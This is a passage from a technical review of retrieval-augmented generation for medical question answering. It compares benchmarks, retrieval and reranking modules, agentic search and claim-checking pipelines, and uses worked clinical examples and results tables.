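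Embedding retrieval generally matched or beat the recall of the long prompts, with 69% fewer tokens on average. Cahoon and colleagues estimate that, at Claude Opus 4.7's prices, it would cut the cost of running the benchmark by $837, or 86%, from about $1.92 to $0.27 per question. The weakest model's recall rose the most, by 0.18.

But no method solved the multi-hop questions. The table shows how much average recall fell on these questions compared with single-hop ones, and how much it fell when the oldest necessary fact was more than 180,000 tokens back.

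| How the model got the record | Fall on multi-hop questions | Fall when a fact was far back |
|---|---|---|
| As many recent notes as fit | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Most recent 180,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Embedding retrieval | 0.13 | Not significant |
| BM25 | 0.14 | Not significant |
| Agentic retrieval (two models) | 0.20 | Not significant |

Recall is the share of required facts that appear in the answer, so it doesn't fall just because a multi-hop question requires more of them. Each fact must have been less likely to appear. Recall fell by 0.10 to 0.12 even when the notes went straight into the prompt, so faulty search cannot be the main explanation.

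In general, many of the facts Opus omitted were in its prompt. Only 63 of the 508 questions needed a fact from more than 180,000 tokens back. Missing every fact in those 63 answers would explain at most 0.12 of Opus's 0.22 shortfall in recall. The rest of the shortfall came from questions whose facts were in its prompt.

The agentic result is a poor guide to agentic retrieval in general. The agents could search only by keyword, and saw only the first 100 characters of each matching note until they opened it. They also stopped early, with Opus averaging about four turns per question out of a limit of 300. Opus's recall was 0.08 higher with recent notes in its prompt instead of agentic search.

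Some of the "omissions" may be reasonable choices about what to include. Cahoon and colleagues looked for other valid interpretations of 100 questions, such as a different time frame, and found at least one for 87 of them. Scoring each answer against whichever reference fitted it best raised average recall by 0.12. The real effect is probably smaller, because taking the best of several scores can only raise the result, and a model may fit a narrower interpretation by luck.

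BRIE also counts every fact equally, so omitting a nosebleed lowers the score as much as omitting an appointment date. Another model judged whether each fact was present. Its agreement with two human annotators was moderate (kappa of 0.51 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.61.

### Short chains of published facts

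Models do much better when the facts are public and the chains are short. MedHopQA is a set of 1,000 questions about diseases, genes and chemicals, mostly related to rare diseases. The US National Library of Medicine created it for a contest described in *Overview of the MedHopQA track at BioCreative IX* (2025). Each question draws on two linked Wikipedia pages, and the answer can be at most three words long. *MedHopQA* (2026) explains that the organizers hid the 1,000 scored questions among 10,000 public ones to make cheating harder.

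One test question is which chromosome contains the gene most often associated with hereditary hemochromatosis, a disease of iron overload, in people of Celtic descent. The gene is HFE, on chromosome 6. A search with the original question may find the page about the disease but miss the page about the gene, because the question doesn't contain "HFE". Taktashov, Biziukova and colleagues (2026), in *MedHopper*, describe this as a basic weakness of searching once. Their system searches in up to three steps and runs on a single consumer graphics card, but it answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

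Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UETQuintet at BioCreative IX*, had a model split such questions into steps and insert each answer into the next search. Their system scored 84%. The contest winners, Jung, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble multi-retrieval methodologies with reasoning model decision in multi-step biomedical QA*, also scored 84%. They produced three candidate answers from different searches and had another model choose among them. (The organizers' overview gives the best score as 87.3%, perhaps because it includes results from outside the official round.)

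These scores partly measure formatting, because the contest counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference text or an accepted synonym. *CaresAl at BioCreative IX Track 1* (Abdel-Salam, Adewunmi and Abayomi, 2025) reports that its model lost points for writing "Chr.2" instead of "Chromosome 2". Better prompts and some cleaning of the output raised the model's score from 20% to 49%. Nguyen and colleagues gained 2.8 points by replacing answers with the titles of matching Wikipedia pages. The same step added only 0.4 points on the contest's other score, which measures whether the answer names the right concept.

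A model can also answer many of the questions without any documents. In *Evaluating Advanced Prompting on Gemini Flash for Multi-Hop Biomedical QA*, Bajaber and Alliheedi (2026) got 68% from Gemini 2.0 Flash with no retrieval, using a prompt that included worked examples and a threat to kidnap the model if it answered incorrectly. The score was 64% without the threat and 43% with a plain prompt. This 25-point difference between prompts is larger than the gap between the best prompt and the winning retrieval system, so we can learn little about which retrieval method is better by comparing teams' scores.

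After the contest, Jung and colleagues replaced their models with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and their full system reached 87%. But Gemini 3 Pro scored the same with only one of the three search methods. In that method, the model writes a passage that might answer the question. The program then searches for similar text and gives the model the best 200 passages. It does not search again based on what it found.

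This probably works because the model learned the connecting fact in training. If it writes "HFE" in its imagined passage, one search can find both the disease and the gene. The model can't do this for a patient's record, because its training data didn't include when that patient took an antibiotic. A system can therefore score well on MedHopQA and still do poorly on BRIE.

### Several clues, longer paths and counting

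BioMedHop, which Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Weaving Multi-Source Evidence for Biomedical Reasoning*, published in June 2026, goes beyond two linked pages. Its 10,045 questions come from knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities and the relations between them, such as "this drug treats this disease". There are four types of task:

- **Matching a pair** means finding what two entities have in common, such as a gene linked to two diseases.
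- **Intersection** means finding the disease that fits three clues, such as a gene, a symptom and a drug.
- **Following a path** means finding a missing disease in a chain of four relations.
- **Counting** means giving the number of diseases that fit such a chain.

Tan and colleagues also built a system for these questions, called BioWeave. A language model first identifies the entities in the question and the type of reasoning it requires. The program then looks for paths in the graph and searches the literature and the web for each link. It matches different names for the same thing, so that "co-trimoxazole" and "trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole" count as one drug. It then gives each piece of evidence a score

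$$s=\beta\,s_{\text{rel}}+(1-\beta)\,s_{\text{ver}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the balance between relevance and reliability. The relevance score $s_{\text{rel}}$ combines similarity of meaning to the question with the number of entities they share. The reliability score $s_{\text{ver}}$ is higher if the source is of a trusted type, if other types of source agree, and if the entities appear in the relevant part of the graph. A language model selects from the highest-scoring evidence and answers the question. If a link is still missing, the program searches for it again.

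The table shows the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4-Turbo. Where there are two figures, the first is with answer options and the second without. ToG-2 is an earlier system that also combines a graph with documents.

| Task | No retrieval | Documents only | ToG-2 | BioWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a pair | 23.0 / 2.4 | 57.6 / 2.4 | 74.2 / 38.5 | 80.4 / 50.6 |
| Intersection | 34.0 / 9.3 | 63.2 / 14.0 | 69.5 / 22.4 | 80.2 / 34.6 |
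| Following a path | 26.7 / 25.5 | 37.8 / 29.1 | 63.1 / 61.8 | 73.2 / 68.6 |
| Counting | 12.5 | 18.4 | 32.5 | 45.4 |
| Average | 18.2 | 30.1 | 49.3 | 59.8 |

BioWeave beat ToG-2 by 10.5 points on average, but it correctly answered only 34.6% of intersection questions without answer options and 45.4% of counting questions. Counting is hard for the same reason as the five-fact example, since missing one disease, or counting one twice under different names, makes the total wrong.

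Answer options made the questions much easier. With document search alone, accuracy on matching pairs rose by almost 35 points when options were given and did not rise without them. On intersection questions, BioWeave scored 46 points lower without options. A model with options needs only enough evidence to prefer one candidate to the others. Most medical exams in this literature provide options, so their scores probably overstate how well models combine evidence when a doctor asks an open question.

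The comparison with document search also favors BioWeave, because Tan and colleagues built the questions from two graphs, Monarch and SPOKE, and BioWeave searches graph sources that include both. A hospital can't count on having a graph that contains the answer to each question. Gaps in the graph also affect the scoring of the counting questions. If a disease fits the pattern but the graph lacks the link, a model that counts the disease is marked wrong.

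BioWeave also helped models newer than GPT-4-Turbo. Across nine models, it scored 38.4 points higher than the same models without retrieval and 11.5 points higher than ToG-2. The largest gain over no retrieval was 43.8 points, for DeepSeek-V4. The models apparently haven't memorized the facts needed for this test, unlike many of the facts in MedHopQA.

A correct answer to a question that requires several pieces of evidence doesn't prove that the system combined the right facts. *Beyond Reachability* (Ling et al., 2026) gives the example of finding diseases associated with the proteins that the cancer drug imatinib targets. One path in the paper's graph goes from imatinib to the protein ABL1 and on to chronic myeloid leukemia, which is a correct answer. Another path reaches the same disease through a contraindication, a reason not to give a drug, and doesn't support the answer. Scoring only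 the final answer would treat the two paths as equally good.

### Whether the right documents are enough

Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) examined each step of multi-hop questions separately in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*. They used general questions based on Wikipedia, not medical ones, and an older model, GPT-4.1-mini. At each step, the model wrote a sub-question and received three passages from BM25. For 2,417 questions with two to four steps, another call to the model judged whether the passages collected so far contained the fact the step required.

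The last column shows how the share of successful steps would fall if each step had a 68.5% chance of success once all earlier steps had succeeded, and no chance otherwise. The actual results closely match these values.

| Step | Passages contained the fact | Predicted for a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 22.0% |

(The match may be partly luck, since only the longer questions have a third or fourth step.)

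Mo and colleagues divided the failures into two groups. In 30.7% of all steps, the search missed the passage that the dataset lists as the source. In another 27.3%, the search found that passage, but it lacked the necessary fact. They call this second problem the fact-grounding gap, and conclude that even a perfect retriever would leave 47% of the failures unsolved. In the warfarin example, the system might find the right discharge letter, but the letter might mention only "a raised INR" without giving the number.

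The 47% depends heavily on the counting method, which uses all the passages collected up to each step. Counting only steps whose own source passage had been found reduces the number lacking the fact from 1,749 to 598, or 18% of the 3,259 steps without adequate evidence. The model also leans toward judging facts missing. In a check of 200 steps, it disagreed with human annotators on 16, and in 12 of those it said the fact was missing when the annotators could find it.

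The gap is probably real, though smaller than the headline figure. When Mo and colleagues fetched 20 passages at each step and used a second model to pick the best three, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 60.9%. Almost all the gain came from steps where the first search had missed the passage. Searching again made no difference for steps where the passage lacked the fact. In 97.7% of those cases, Mo and colleagues found no passage in the collection that stated it.

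On three-step questions, searching again and adding more passages at every step lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, probably because the extra passages misled the model at later steps. Adding passages only where a small classifier had detected a missing fact raised accuracy by 2.1 points.

So even the right document may not contain the answer. But these failures mostly come from gaps in the documents, and are weak evidence about whether a model can combine facts it does have. BRIE is better evidence of that, because its reference facts come from the record and most of them were in the long prompts.

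### The integration claim and current models

With one well-worded search, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 87% of MedHopQA, a test of short chains of published facts, under stricter scoring than the official version. Ngo and colleagues' 2024 conclusion that even the most advanced models struggled to integrate information is therefore out of date for such questions. Longer chains and open questions with several clues may still be difficult, but the detailed results for those come from GPT-4-Turbo, an older model.

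For questions about patient records, a strong language model with retrieval is still not enough, even among models released in 2026. How badly these models fail depends on how many of their omissions a doctor would consider important. Applying the full 0.12 allowance for other interpretations would raise Claude Opus 4.7's recall from 0.78 to 0.90. Even then, if misses were independent, it would omit at least one fact from 41% of answers that need five.

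The BRIE experiments show a need for a module that checks for missing facts, but none of them tested whether one would work. Better search could recover facts from old notes with less computation than longer prompts, but it would not stop models from omitting facts already in the prompt. Newer models may omit less. Cahoon and colleagues generated another 1,000 questions from 2026 admissions, on which Qwen 3.5 27B had an average recall of 0.70, compared with 0.73 on the original set, so the test has not become easier with newer records.

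## Experiments with modules that improve what is retrieved

A retrieval module can rewrite the query, reorder or discard the results, or search again. For the warfarin question, it might find the passage on INR checks that the first search missed, but it could not stop the model from leaving the advice out of its answer.

Whether a module looks useful depends on the baseline. Suppose a model scores 70% alone, 66% with standard RAG, and 69% with standard RAG plus a module. The module gains 3 points over standard RAG, but the model still scores 1 point higher alone, so a hospital would do better without retrieval.

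### Filtering passages and rewriting the query

Kim and colleagues' experts had found that retrieval returned too many irrelevant passages and too little of the necessary evidence, so the team tested two modules to address these failures.

The first module is a filter. A small model takes the question and one passage, and answers "Yes" if the passage contains supporting evidence or "No" if it does not. The program then drops every passage marked "No". Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for this job on the experts' 3,200 relevance judgments. Before this training, Llama kept 57% of the relevant passages, and 48% of what it kept was relevant. Training raised these figures to 66% and 59%. GPT-4o, without this training, kept only 32% of the relevant passages, but 70% of what it kept was relevant.

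At these rates, the trained filter would keep about 2.3 of the 3.5 relevant passages in a typical search, along with 1.6 irrelevant ones. A much larger share of the passages would then be relevant, but the filter would discard about a third of the relevant ones.

The second module rewrites the query. The model answers the question step by step without any documents, and the program then searches with this reasoning instead of the question. On MedQA, the filter classified 32% of the passages found this way as relevant, compared with 13% of those found with the original questions. On the experts' data, the filter wrongly accepted about one in eight irrelevant passages. If it does the same on MedQA, such errors could account for most of the 13% but less than half of the 32%.

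The exam vignette about the 71-year-old woman with bruises shows how the two modules work together:

1. The model answers without documents. It reasons that her irregular heartbeat is probably atrial fibrillation, that her long-term medication is probably warfarin, and that the antibiotic for her urinary infection probably strengthened its effect.
2. The retriever receives this reasoning as its query. Because the query now contains "warfarin" and "antibiotic", the search returns passages about the interaction and not about bruising in general.
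3. The filter checks each passage. It keeps one that explains the interaction and drops one about warfarin doses after heart surgery.
4. The model answers again, using the passages that are left.

If the first answer had instead been a low platelet count, the search would have returned passages about platelets. The filter might well have accepted them, since they explain bruising. Rewriting therefore probably works best when the model is already close to the right answer.

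The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B with up to 32 passages. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

| Exam | Model alone | Standard RAG | Filter only | Rewriting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| MMLU (three medical subjects) | 73.8 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 77.2 | 80.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (medical part) | 62.0 | 64.2 | 60.2 | 61.8 | 63.1 |
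| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 21.8 |

The full pipeline scored 12 points higher than the model alone on MedMCQA and 8.2 points higher on MedXpertQA, but standard RAG accounted for 9.2 and 4.4 of those points, respectively. The modules helped most on MedQA, where standard RAG scored below the model alone and the full pipeline scored more than 10 points above standard RAG. Each module gave inconsistent results when used alone. On MMLU-Pro, for example, both scored below standard RAG.

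The combined pipeline raised GPT-4o's score over the model alone by up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 points on MedXpertQA. It brought no gain on the other three exams, where GPT-4o alone scored between 86% and 93%. With eight passages, standard RAG lowered GPT-4o's MedQA score from 92.2% to 90.4%, and the two modules recovered most of that loss, raising the score to 91.8%.

The GPT-4o gains are also uncertain. Kim and colleagues used at most 500 questions per exam, so a 3.4-point gain is at most 17 questions. The reported gains are the best of six settings for the number of passages, and the p-values (0.013 and 0.027) would not be significant after a strict correction for testing five exams.

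Another reason to expect smaller gains in practice is that the prompt for the first answer includes the exam's answer options, so the rewritten query can draw on them. A doctor's open question doesn't come with answer options.

The pipeline requires one extra full answer from the main model and one judgment per passage from the filter. With 32 passages, that makes 33 extra calls, but the 32 filter calls each produce a single word and can run at the same time.

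### Reranking

A reranker reorders passages instead of discarding them. In embedding retrieval, the encoder converts the question and the passage into vectors separately, so it never compares the two texts directly. A cross-encoder reranker reads both as one text and outputs a relevance score. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025), which describes a search system for the UK's NICE guidelines, explains that this judgment takes more account of context but requires more computation. For example, a cross-encoder could give a lower score to a passage about warfarin that discusses the wrong antibiotic.

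A cross-encoder takes a lot of compute because it must run again for every pair of question and passage. Scoring all 54 million passages in MedRAG would take 54 million runs per question. Systems therefore use a fast retriever to fetch perhaps 100 candidates, score each one with the cross-encoder, and pass the best few to the language model. These steps run once, and the reranker cannot recover a passage that the retriever missed.

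*ModernBERT + ColBERT* (2025) uses a cheaper method for biomedical questions. ColBERT stores a vector for each token in a passage, and scores the passage as

$$s(q,d)=\sum_i \max_j\; q_i\cdot d_j$$

where $q_i$ and $d_j$ are the vectors of the question's and the passage's tokens. For each token in the question, the formula finds the closest token in the passage and adds up these best matches. The system can compute the passage vectors in advance, which makes ColBERT much faster than a cross-encoder at similar accuracy.

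Reranking has less controlled evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. *Dissecting Medical RAG* (2026) tested the parts of a pipeline that classified questions, rewrote queries and reranked passages, and concluded that reranking mattered more than complexity. But it compared the parts with one another, which doesn't show whether the pipeline beats the model alone. In the German oral cancer study, Vollmer and colleagues reranked the passages in every run with retrieval, so their results can't separate the effect of reranking from that of retrieval. The clearest gain is from outside medicine. In the multi-hop tests by Mo and colleagues, fetching more passages and reranking them raised accuracy by 9 points.

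### Follow-up questions in several rounds

All the methods so far search once for each question. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions*, introduced i-MedRAG, which they describe as the first medical system to add follow-up queries to RAG. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and writes $n$ search queries.
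2. For each query, standard RAG retrieves passages and writes a short answer.
3. The program adds each query and its answer to a history.
4. The model reads the history and writes $n$ new queries. This repeats until there have been $m$ rounds.
5. The model answers the original question from the history, without seeing the passages themselves.

The method always runs a fixed number of rounds, even if it finds the answer earlier. With $m$ rounds of $n$ queries each, it needs $m$ calls to write the queries, $mn$ to answer them and one for the final answer. Four rounds take 9 calls with one query each and 17 with three, compared with one call for standard RAG.

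One exam question describes a man with bladder cancer whose ears started ringing a week after chemotherapy, and asks how the drug responsible works. GPT-3.5 alone incorrectly answered that the drug generates free radicals. With standard RAG, it replied that it couldn't answer because no document named the drug. With i-MedRAG, the first two searches also failed, but a third search, for which chemotherapy drug for this cancer causes hearing loss, found cisplatin. A fourth search, for how cisplatin works, found the correct answer, that it cross-links DNA.

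Xiong and colleagues compared i-MedRAG with both the model alone and standard RAG.

| Model and exam | Model alone | Standard RAG | i-MedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MedQA | 65.0 | 66.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 64.7 | 66.5 | 73.6 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU medical subsets | 72.9 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU medical subsets | 77.2 | 78.1 | 78.4 |

More rounds generally helped on MedQA, whose case vignettes often require working out one fact before looking up the next. On MMLU, accuracy leveled off or fell after one or two rounds. A developer would therefore need to know in advance how many steps each question requires, and the best number of rounds also differs between models.

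i-MedRAG gave almost no benefit in a later test. *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Riccio, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 862 questions that fewer than half of the models in an earlier evaluation had answered correctly. The model scored 23.4% alone and 23.7% when i-MedRAG retrieved evidence before it started to reason.

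Moving the search to after the model's first answer helped a little more. A second model criticized that answer, and a third decided whether a search could supply what was missing. If so, the third model wrote a narrow query, and the first model reconsidered its answer using a summary of the results. Accuracy rose to 26.3%, or 25 more correct answers than the model alone. Searching after the first answer but without the criticism gave 24.4%. Riccio and colleagues advise caution about differences of around one point, so only the full version's gain is worth much attention.

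They also report that adding targeted retrieval to a panel of simulated specialists who already received criticism raised its score by 6 points, from 20.3% to 26.3%. However, the panel had scored below GPT-4o-mini working alone before retrieval was added, and afterwards it only matched GPT-4o-mini with the same kind of retrieval. Using a panel therefore required more computation without improving accuracy.

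### Searching against a rival diagnosis

Query rewriting can fail if the search returns passages about a condition that resembles the right one. Contrastive Hypothesis Retrieval (CHR), which *Ruling Out to Rule In* introduced in April 2026, tries to steer the search away from the most likely wrong answer. A language model reads the question and the answer options and writes two short texts in one call. One, $H^+$, describes the likely correct answer, and the other, $H^-$, describes the most plausible wrong one. The program scores each passage $d$ as

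$$S(d)=\cos(d,H^+)-\lambda\cos(d,H^-)$$

and passes the top five to the model. There is no second round.

For the woman with bruises, $H^+$ might describe the warfarin interaction and $H^-$ a low platelet count. Suppose a passage about the interaction has a similarity of 0.80 to $H^+$ and 0.55 to $H^-$, while a general passage about bruising in older people has similarities of 0.78 and 0.76. The two passages are almost tied on similarity to $H^+$ alone, but with $\lambda=1$ they score 0.25 and 0.02.

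The method fails when the two texts are nearly the same, because the subtraction removes what the passages should contain. This caused about 23% of the failures in an analysis of the version with fixed $\lambda$. A revised version lowers $\lambda$ as the similarity $c$ between the two texts rises. In the simplest variant, $\lambda=1-c$, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.1. With Llama-3-8B writing the answers, the best variant raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 59.8%.

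In one example, a man with a tremor and stiffness improves on an antiviral drug, and the question is which drug. The text for $H^+$ described Parkinson's disease but named levodopa, which is not an antiviral. A search with $H^+$ alone returned cases in which drugs had caused similar symptoms, and the model chose ribavirin. The text for $H^-$ described a viral brain infection. Subtracting $H^-$ retrieved passages about amantadine, an antiviral that also treats Parkinson's disease, and the model answered correctly.

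CHR with $\lambda=1$ beat standard RAG on average across MedQA, BioASQ and the MMLU medical subsets, by 16.8 points with Llama-3-8B, 8.4 with Qwen2.5-7B and 7.2 with Gemma-2-9B. It also beat four other query-expansion methods. It needs one extra call of about 300 tokens, a tenth of the output of the alternative that generates the most.

The main comparison doesn't include the models without retrieval, and the standard RAG scores look too low. Llama-3-8B with standard RAG got 41.8% on BioASQ, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. Problems with the prompt or answer extraction may have lowered these scores.

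A second problem is that a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the two texts, so CHR may partly pass on the larger model's knowledge. The best MedQA score for any version of CHR was 55.5%, while the two studies that published scores for Qwen2.5-72B without retrieval reported 55.6% and 81.9%. Asking the larger model to answer the questions directly would probably have worked at least as well.

### Knowledge graphs

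A typical knowledge-graph system finds the drugs and diseases named in the question and matches them to entries in the graph. It follows the links between those entries until it finds a connecting path or reaches a limit on the number of links, then puts the resulting facts in the prompt.

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version for diagnosis that shares the name MedRAG. Its graph arranges diseases in a hierarchy and records how similar ones differ. The system adds these differences to the prompt, along with evidence from the patient's record. It has the same aim as CHR, but it takes the distinctions from the graph, where experts can check them, instead of from a model's guess about a rival diagnosis.

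BioWeave has the best-controlled result. It beat both the models alone and an earlier graph system, but the questions were built from graphs it could search. Hospitals would also have to keep their graphs up to date. The review *Retrieval-augmented generation and agentic AI in healthcare* (Zhu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of standardized evaluation among the obstacles to routine use. Without standardized evaluation, it is hard to say how graphs compare with simpler modules.

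### Agentic retrieval

The usual loop in agentic retrieval is called ReAct. At each turn, the model writes its reasoning and then either runs a search or gives its answer. Most systems limit the number of turns.

A model that decides for itself when to stop may stop too early. *TC–RAG* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) replaces this decision with an explicit rule. The system calculates the model's uncertainty after each action and accepts a conclusion only when it is below a threshold $\sigma$. Otherwise, the model usually has to continue its analysis. It can also delete misleading passages from its memory, whereas ordinary loops keep such passages until the end.

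Jiang and colleagues prove that the process always ends if every valid action lowers the uncertainty by at least some amount $\epsilon$. It would then take at most about $(s_0-\sigma)/\epsilon$ steps from a starting value $s_0$. This condition may fail if a search returns contradictory evidence. Low uncertainty also doesn't mean the answer is right, as Han and colleagues found when they gave models incorrect web pages. TC-RAG reports an accuracy gain of more than 7.2% over existing methods on seven medical and general datasets, which is not the same as a gain over the model alone.

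The largest medical test is in radiology, where Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, compared 25 models alone, with standard RAG, and with a multi-step system. The system works in five steps:

1. A model extracts the key concepts from the question.
2. A supervisor program assigns each answer option to a separate research module.
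3. Each module searches Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, and refines its queries when needed.
4. GPT-4o-mini helps to turn the findings into a report with evidence for and against each option.
5. The model under test reads the report and chooses an answer.

On 104 questions, average accuracy was 67% for the models alone, 69% with standard RAG and 75% with the report. On another 65 questions from a radiology board exam, average accuracy rose from 81% without retrieval to 88% with the report.

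All 25 models read reports from the same system instead of running these searches themselves, so the study mainly measures how well they use another system's research. It provides little evidence about whether GPT-5, for example, would search well by itself.

Wind and colleagues also report how many wrong answers the system corrected, which most studies leave out. Subtracting the net change in correct answers from this number gives the number of correct answers the system made wrong. The table shows both numbers for six models, out of 104 questions.

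| Model | Correct alone | Correct with standard RAG | Correct with report | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85 | 83 | 92 | 7 | 0 |
| o3 | 89 | 88 | 91 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79 | 83 | 89 | 13 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 82 | 83 | 6 | 8 |
| Mistral Large | 75 | 77 | 84 | 13 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 | 61 | 74 | 24 | 7 |

The study concludes that models with more than 200 billion parameters gained little, and their gain as a group was not statistically significant. But the report corrected 7 of GPT-5's 19 errors without making any of its correct answers wrong. Average accuracy across the six models in this group rose by 3 points with the report and did not change with standard RAG. The test had only 104 questions, so a real gain of this size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

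The average time per question rose from 54 seconds for the models alone to 324 seconds with the report. The slowest model, Qwen3-235B, went from 97 seconds to 28 minutes and got one more question right. This delay might be acceptable for a difficult case that a radiologist can return to later, but not in an emergency.

The reports also helped a radiologist, who answered 51% of the 104 questions correctly without help and 68% with the reports. This is better evidence than the models' scores that the search found something useful, but it comes from one person, who may have remembered some questions from the first attempt.

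### Whether stronger models make these modules unnecessary

The main objection to building retrieval modules is that better models make them unnecessary. A strong model with a search tool can rewrite its own queries, ask follow-up questions and ignore bad results. A hospital that spends a year building a filter might find that the next model works just as well without it.

Several studies suggest that better retrieval helps strong models less, and that the choice of model can matter more. The two modules that Kim and colleagues tested helped Llama-3.1-8B on most exams but GPT-4o only on the hardest two. In the study by Riccio and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini in the same specialist pipeline added almost 10 points, more than three times what targeted retrieval had added to GPT-4o-mini alone. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that, among older open-weight models, the choice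 of model mattered more than the choice of retriever or document collection. On MedHopQA, Gemini 3 Pro did as well with one search method as with three.

Specialized modules may also fail on tasks they were not built for. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) tested a general search agent on two difficult retrieval benchmarks, neither specifically medical. The same agent did well on varied tasks, while specialized systems got much worse outside their own area. The agent needed more computing power than standard retrieval, but that may matter less to a hospital than having to maintain a separate module for each type of question.

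Giving a model a search tool has not always helped. In *AgenticRag-R1* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 84% on MedQA by itself but 79% with a ReAct loop. After training in how to search and manage its memory, the model reached 87%. Searching well therefore seems to be a separate skill from answering medical questions, at least in small models. The direction of these changes is more informative than the scores, because a larger model graded the answers and 84% is surprisingly high for such a small model.

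The problem also appears with stronger models when the question is about a patient's record. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tested GPT 5.3, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Scout in three setups: a single-turn answer from the relevant parts of the chart, an agent given the same material, and an agent that had to find the material itself. Diagnosis was the only task on which the searching agent beat the single-turn answer for all three models. Giving the agent the material made little difference, so any disadvantage of the agents probably came more from working over many turns than from failing to find the evidence. The paper suggests that a scripted search followed by a single answer may work better when the necessary context is predictable. In BRIE, Claude Opus 4.7 also recalled fewer facts when it ran its own keyword searches than when its prompt included recent notes.

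An agent also has to detect when it needs help. Riccio and colleagues let models request another specialist on 894 hard questions. GPT-4.1-mini got 75% of them wrong but made only 3 requests, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini made 219. Requesting a specialist is different from running a search, but a model that doesn't detect missing information is unlikely to search for it.

The objection is probably right about filters and query rewriting for published medical knowledge, where strong models can already supply most of the search terms and answer well despite irrelevant passages. It is weaker for patient records, whose contents no model learns in training. A scripted search for a patient's last INR results and current prescriptions could be cheaper and more predictable than an agent. None of these experiments tested whether adding a filter or reranker improves the clinical answers of a 2026 frontier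 model that has its own search tool. A hospital would need that comparison before building either module.

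## Experiments with modules that check the answer

Even with better retrieval, a model can misread a good passage or invent a dose. Verification modules are designed to catch such errors. Most split an answer into single claims, find evidence for each one and check whether the evidence supports it. Depending on the results, they then keep the answer, revise it, search again or refuse to answer.

A system that checks its answers also runs more searches and calls the model more often than standard RAG, and either could raise accuracy by itself. To isolate the effect of the check, researchers would have to run the same searches and the same number of calls with the verdicts shuffled. None of the studies below did this. The next best evidence comes from ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, but several of the studies have no ablation that shows whether the check itself helps.

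### One answer through a check

Suppose the doctor decides to take the patient off warfarin and asks what dose of apixaban, a newer anti-clotting drug, the patient needs for her irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation). The model drafts this answer: "The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day, reduced to 2.5 mg from the age of 75. This patient is 71, so she should take 5 mg. She will not need routine INR checks."

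Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, describe a typical version of the procedure, where ESC stands for the European Society of Cardiology. After the draft, it works as follows:

1. A small model splits the draft into claims. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which includes a prompt for this step, requires each claim to state exactly one checkable proposition and to make sense without the rest of the answer. "She will not need routine INR checks" therefore becomes "Patients who take apixaban do not need routine INR checks".
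2. The same model labels each claim as a general guideline statement or a statement about this patient.
3. For each general statement, the retriever fetches the five closest guideline passages.
4. The small model decides whether the passages support the claim, refute it or leave it open.
5. A stronger model rewrites the answer to fix the refuted claims. The program then checks the new answer in the same way, for up to three rewrites.

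The verdicts on the apixaban answer might look like this.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The usual dose of apixaban for atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice a day | Supported | A passage gives this dose |
| The dose falls to 2.5 mg from the age of 75 | Refuted | The guideline requires two of three criteria: age of at least 80, weight of at most 60 kg, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) of at least 133 µmol/L |
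| This patient is 71 | Unverifiable | It is about the patient |
| This patient should take 5 mg twice a day | Unverifiable | It is an inference about the patient |
| Patients who take apixaban do not need routine INR checks | Unverifiable | None of the five passages mentions it |

The rewrite would correct a real error by replacing the age limit with the three criteria. But the pipeline never checks the 5 mg dose, the claim the doctor will act on, because it automatically marks inferences about an individual as unverifiable. It then leaves unverifiable claims in the answer. If the patient weighs 55 kg and has a creatinine of 150, she meets two criteria and 5 mg is too much. The rewrite might also correct her dose, but the procedure doesn't ensure that.

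The draft also leaves out the need to wait until her INR is below 2 before starting apixaban. No step would catch this omission, because a claim check only tests what the answer contains. It would also miss the omissions found by Kim et al. and Cahoon et al.

### Checks that trigger another search

Some systems search again when evidence is missing. *MedTrust-RAG* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2025) checks the evidence before answering. A language model acting as a verifier reads the top 32 passages from a combined keyword and embedding search. If they are sufficient, it writes out the reasoning with a citation for each statement, and a second model answers from that reasoning alone. Otherwise, the verifier describes what is missing, and the program adds this description to the query and searches again, for at most three rounds.

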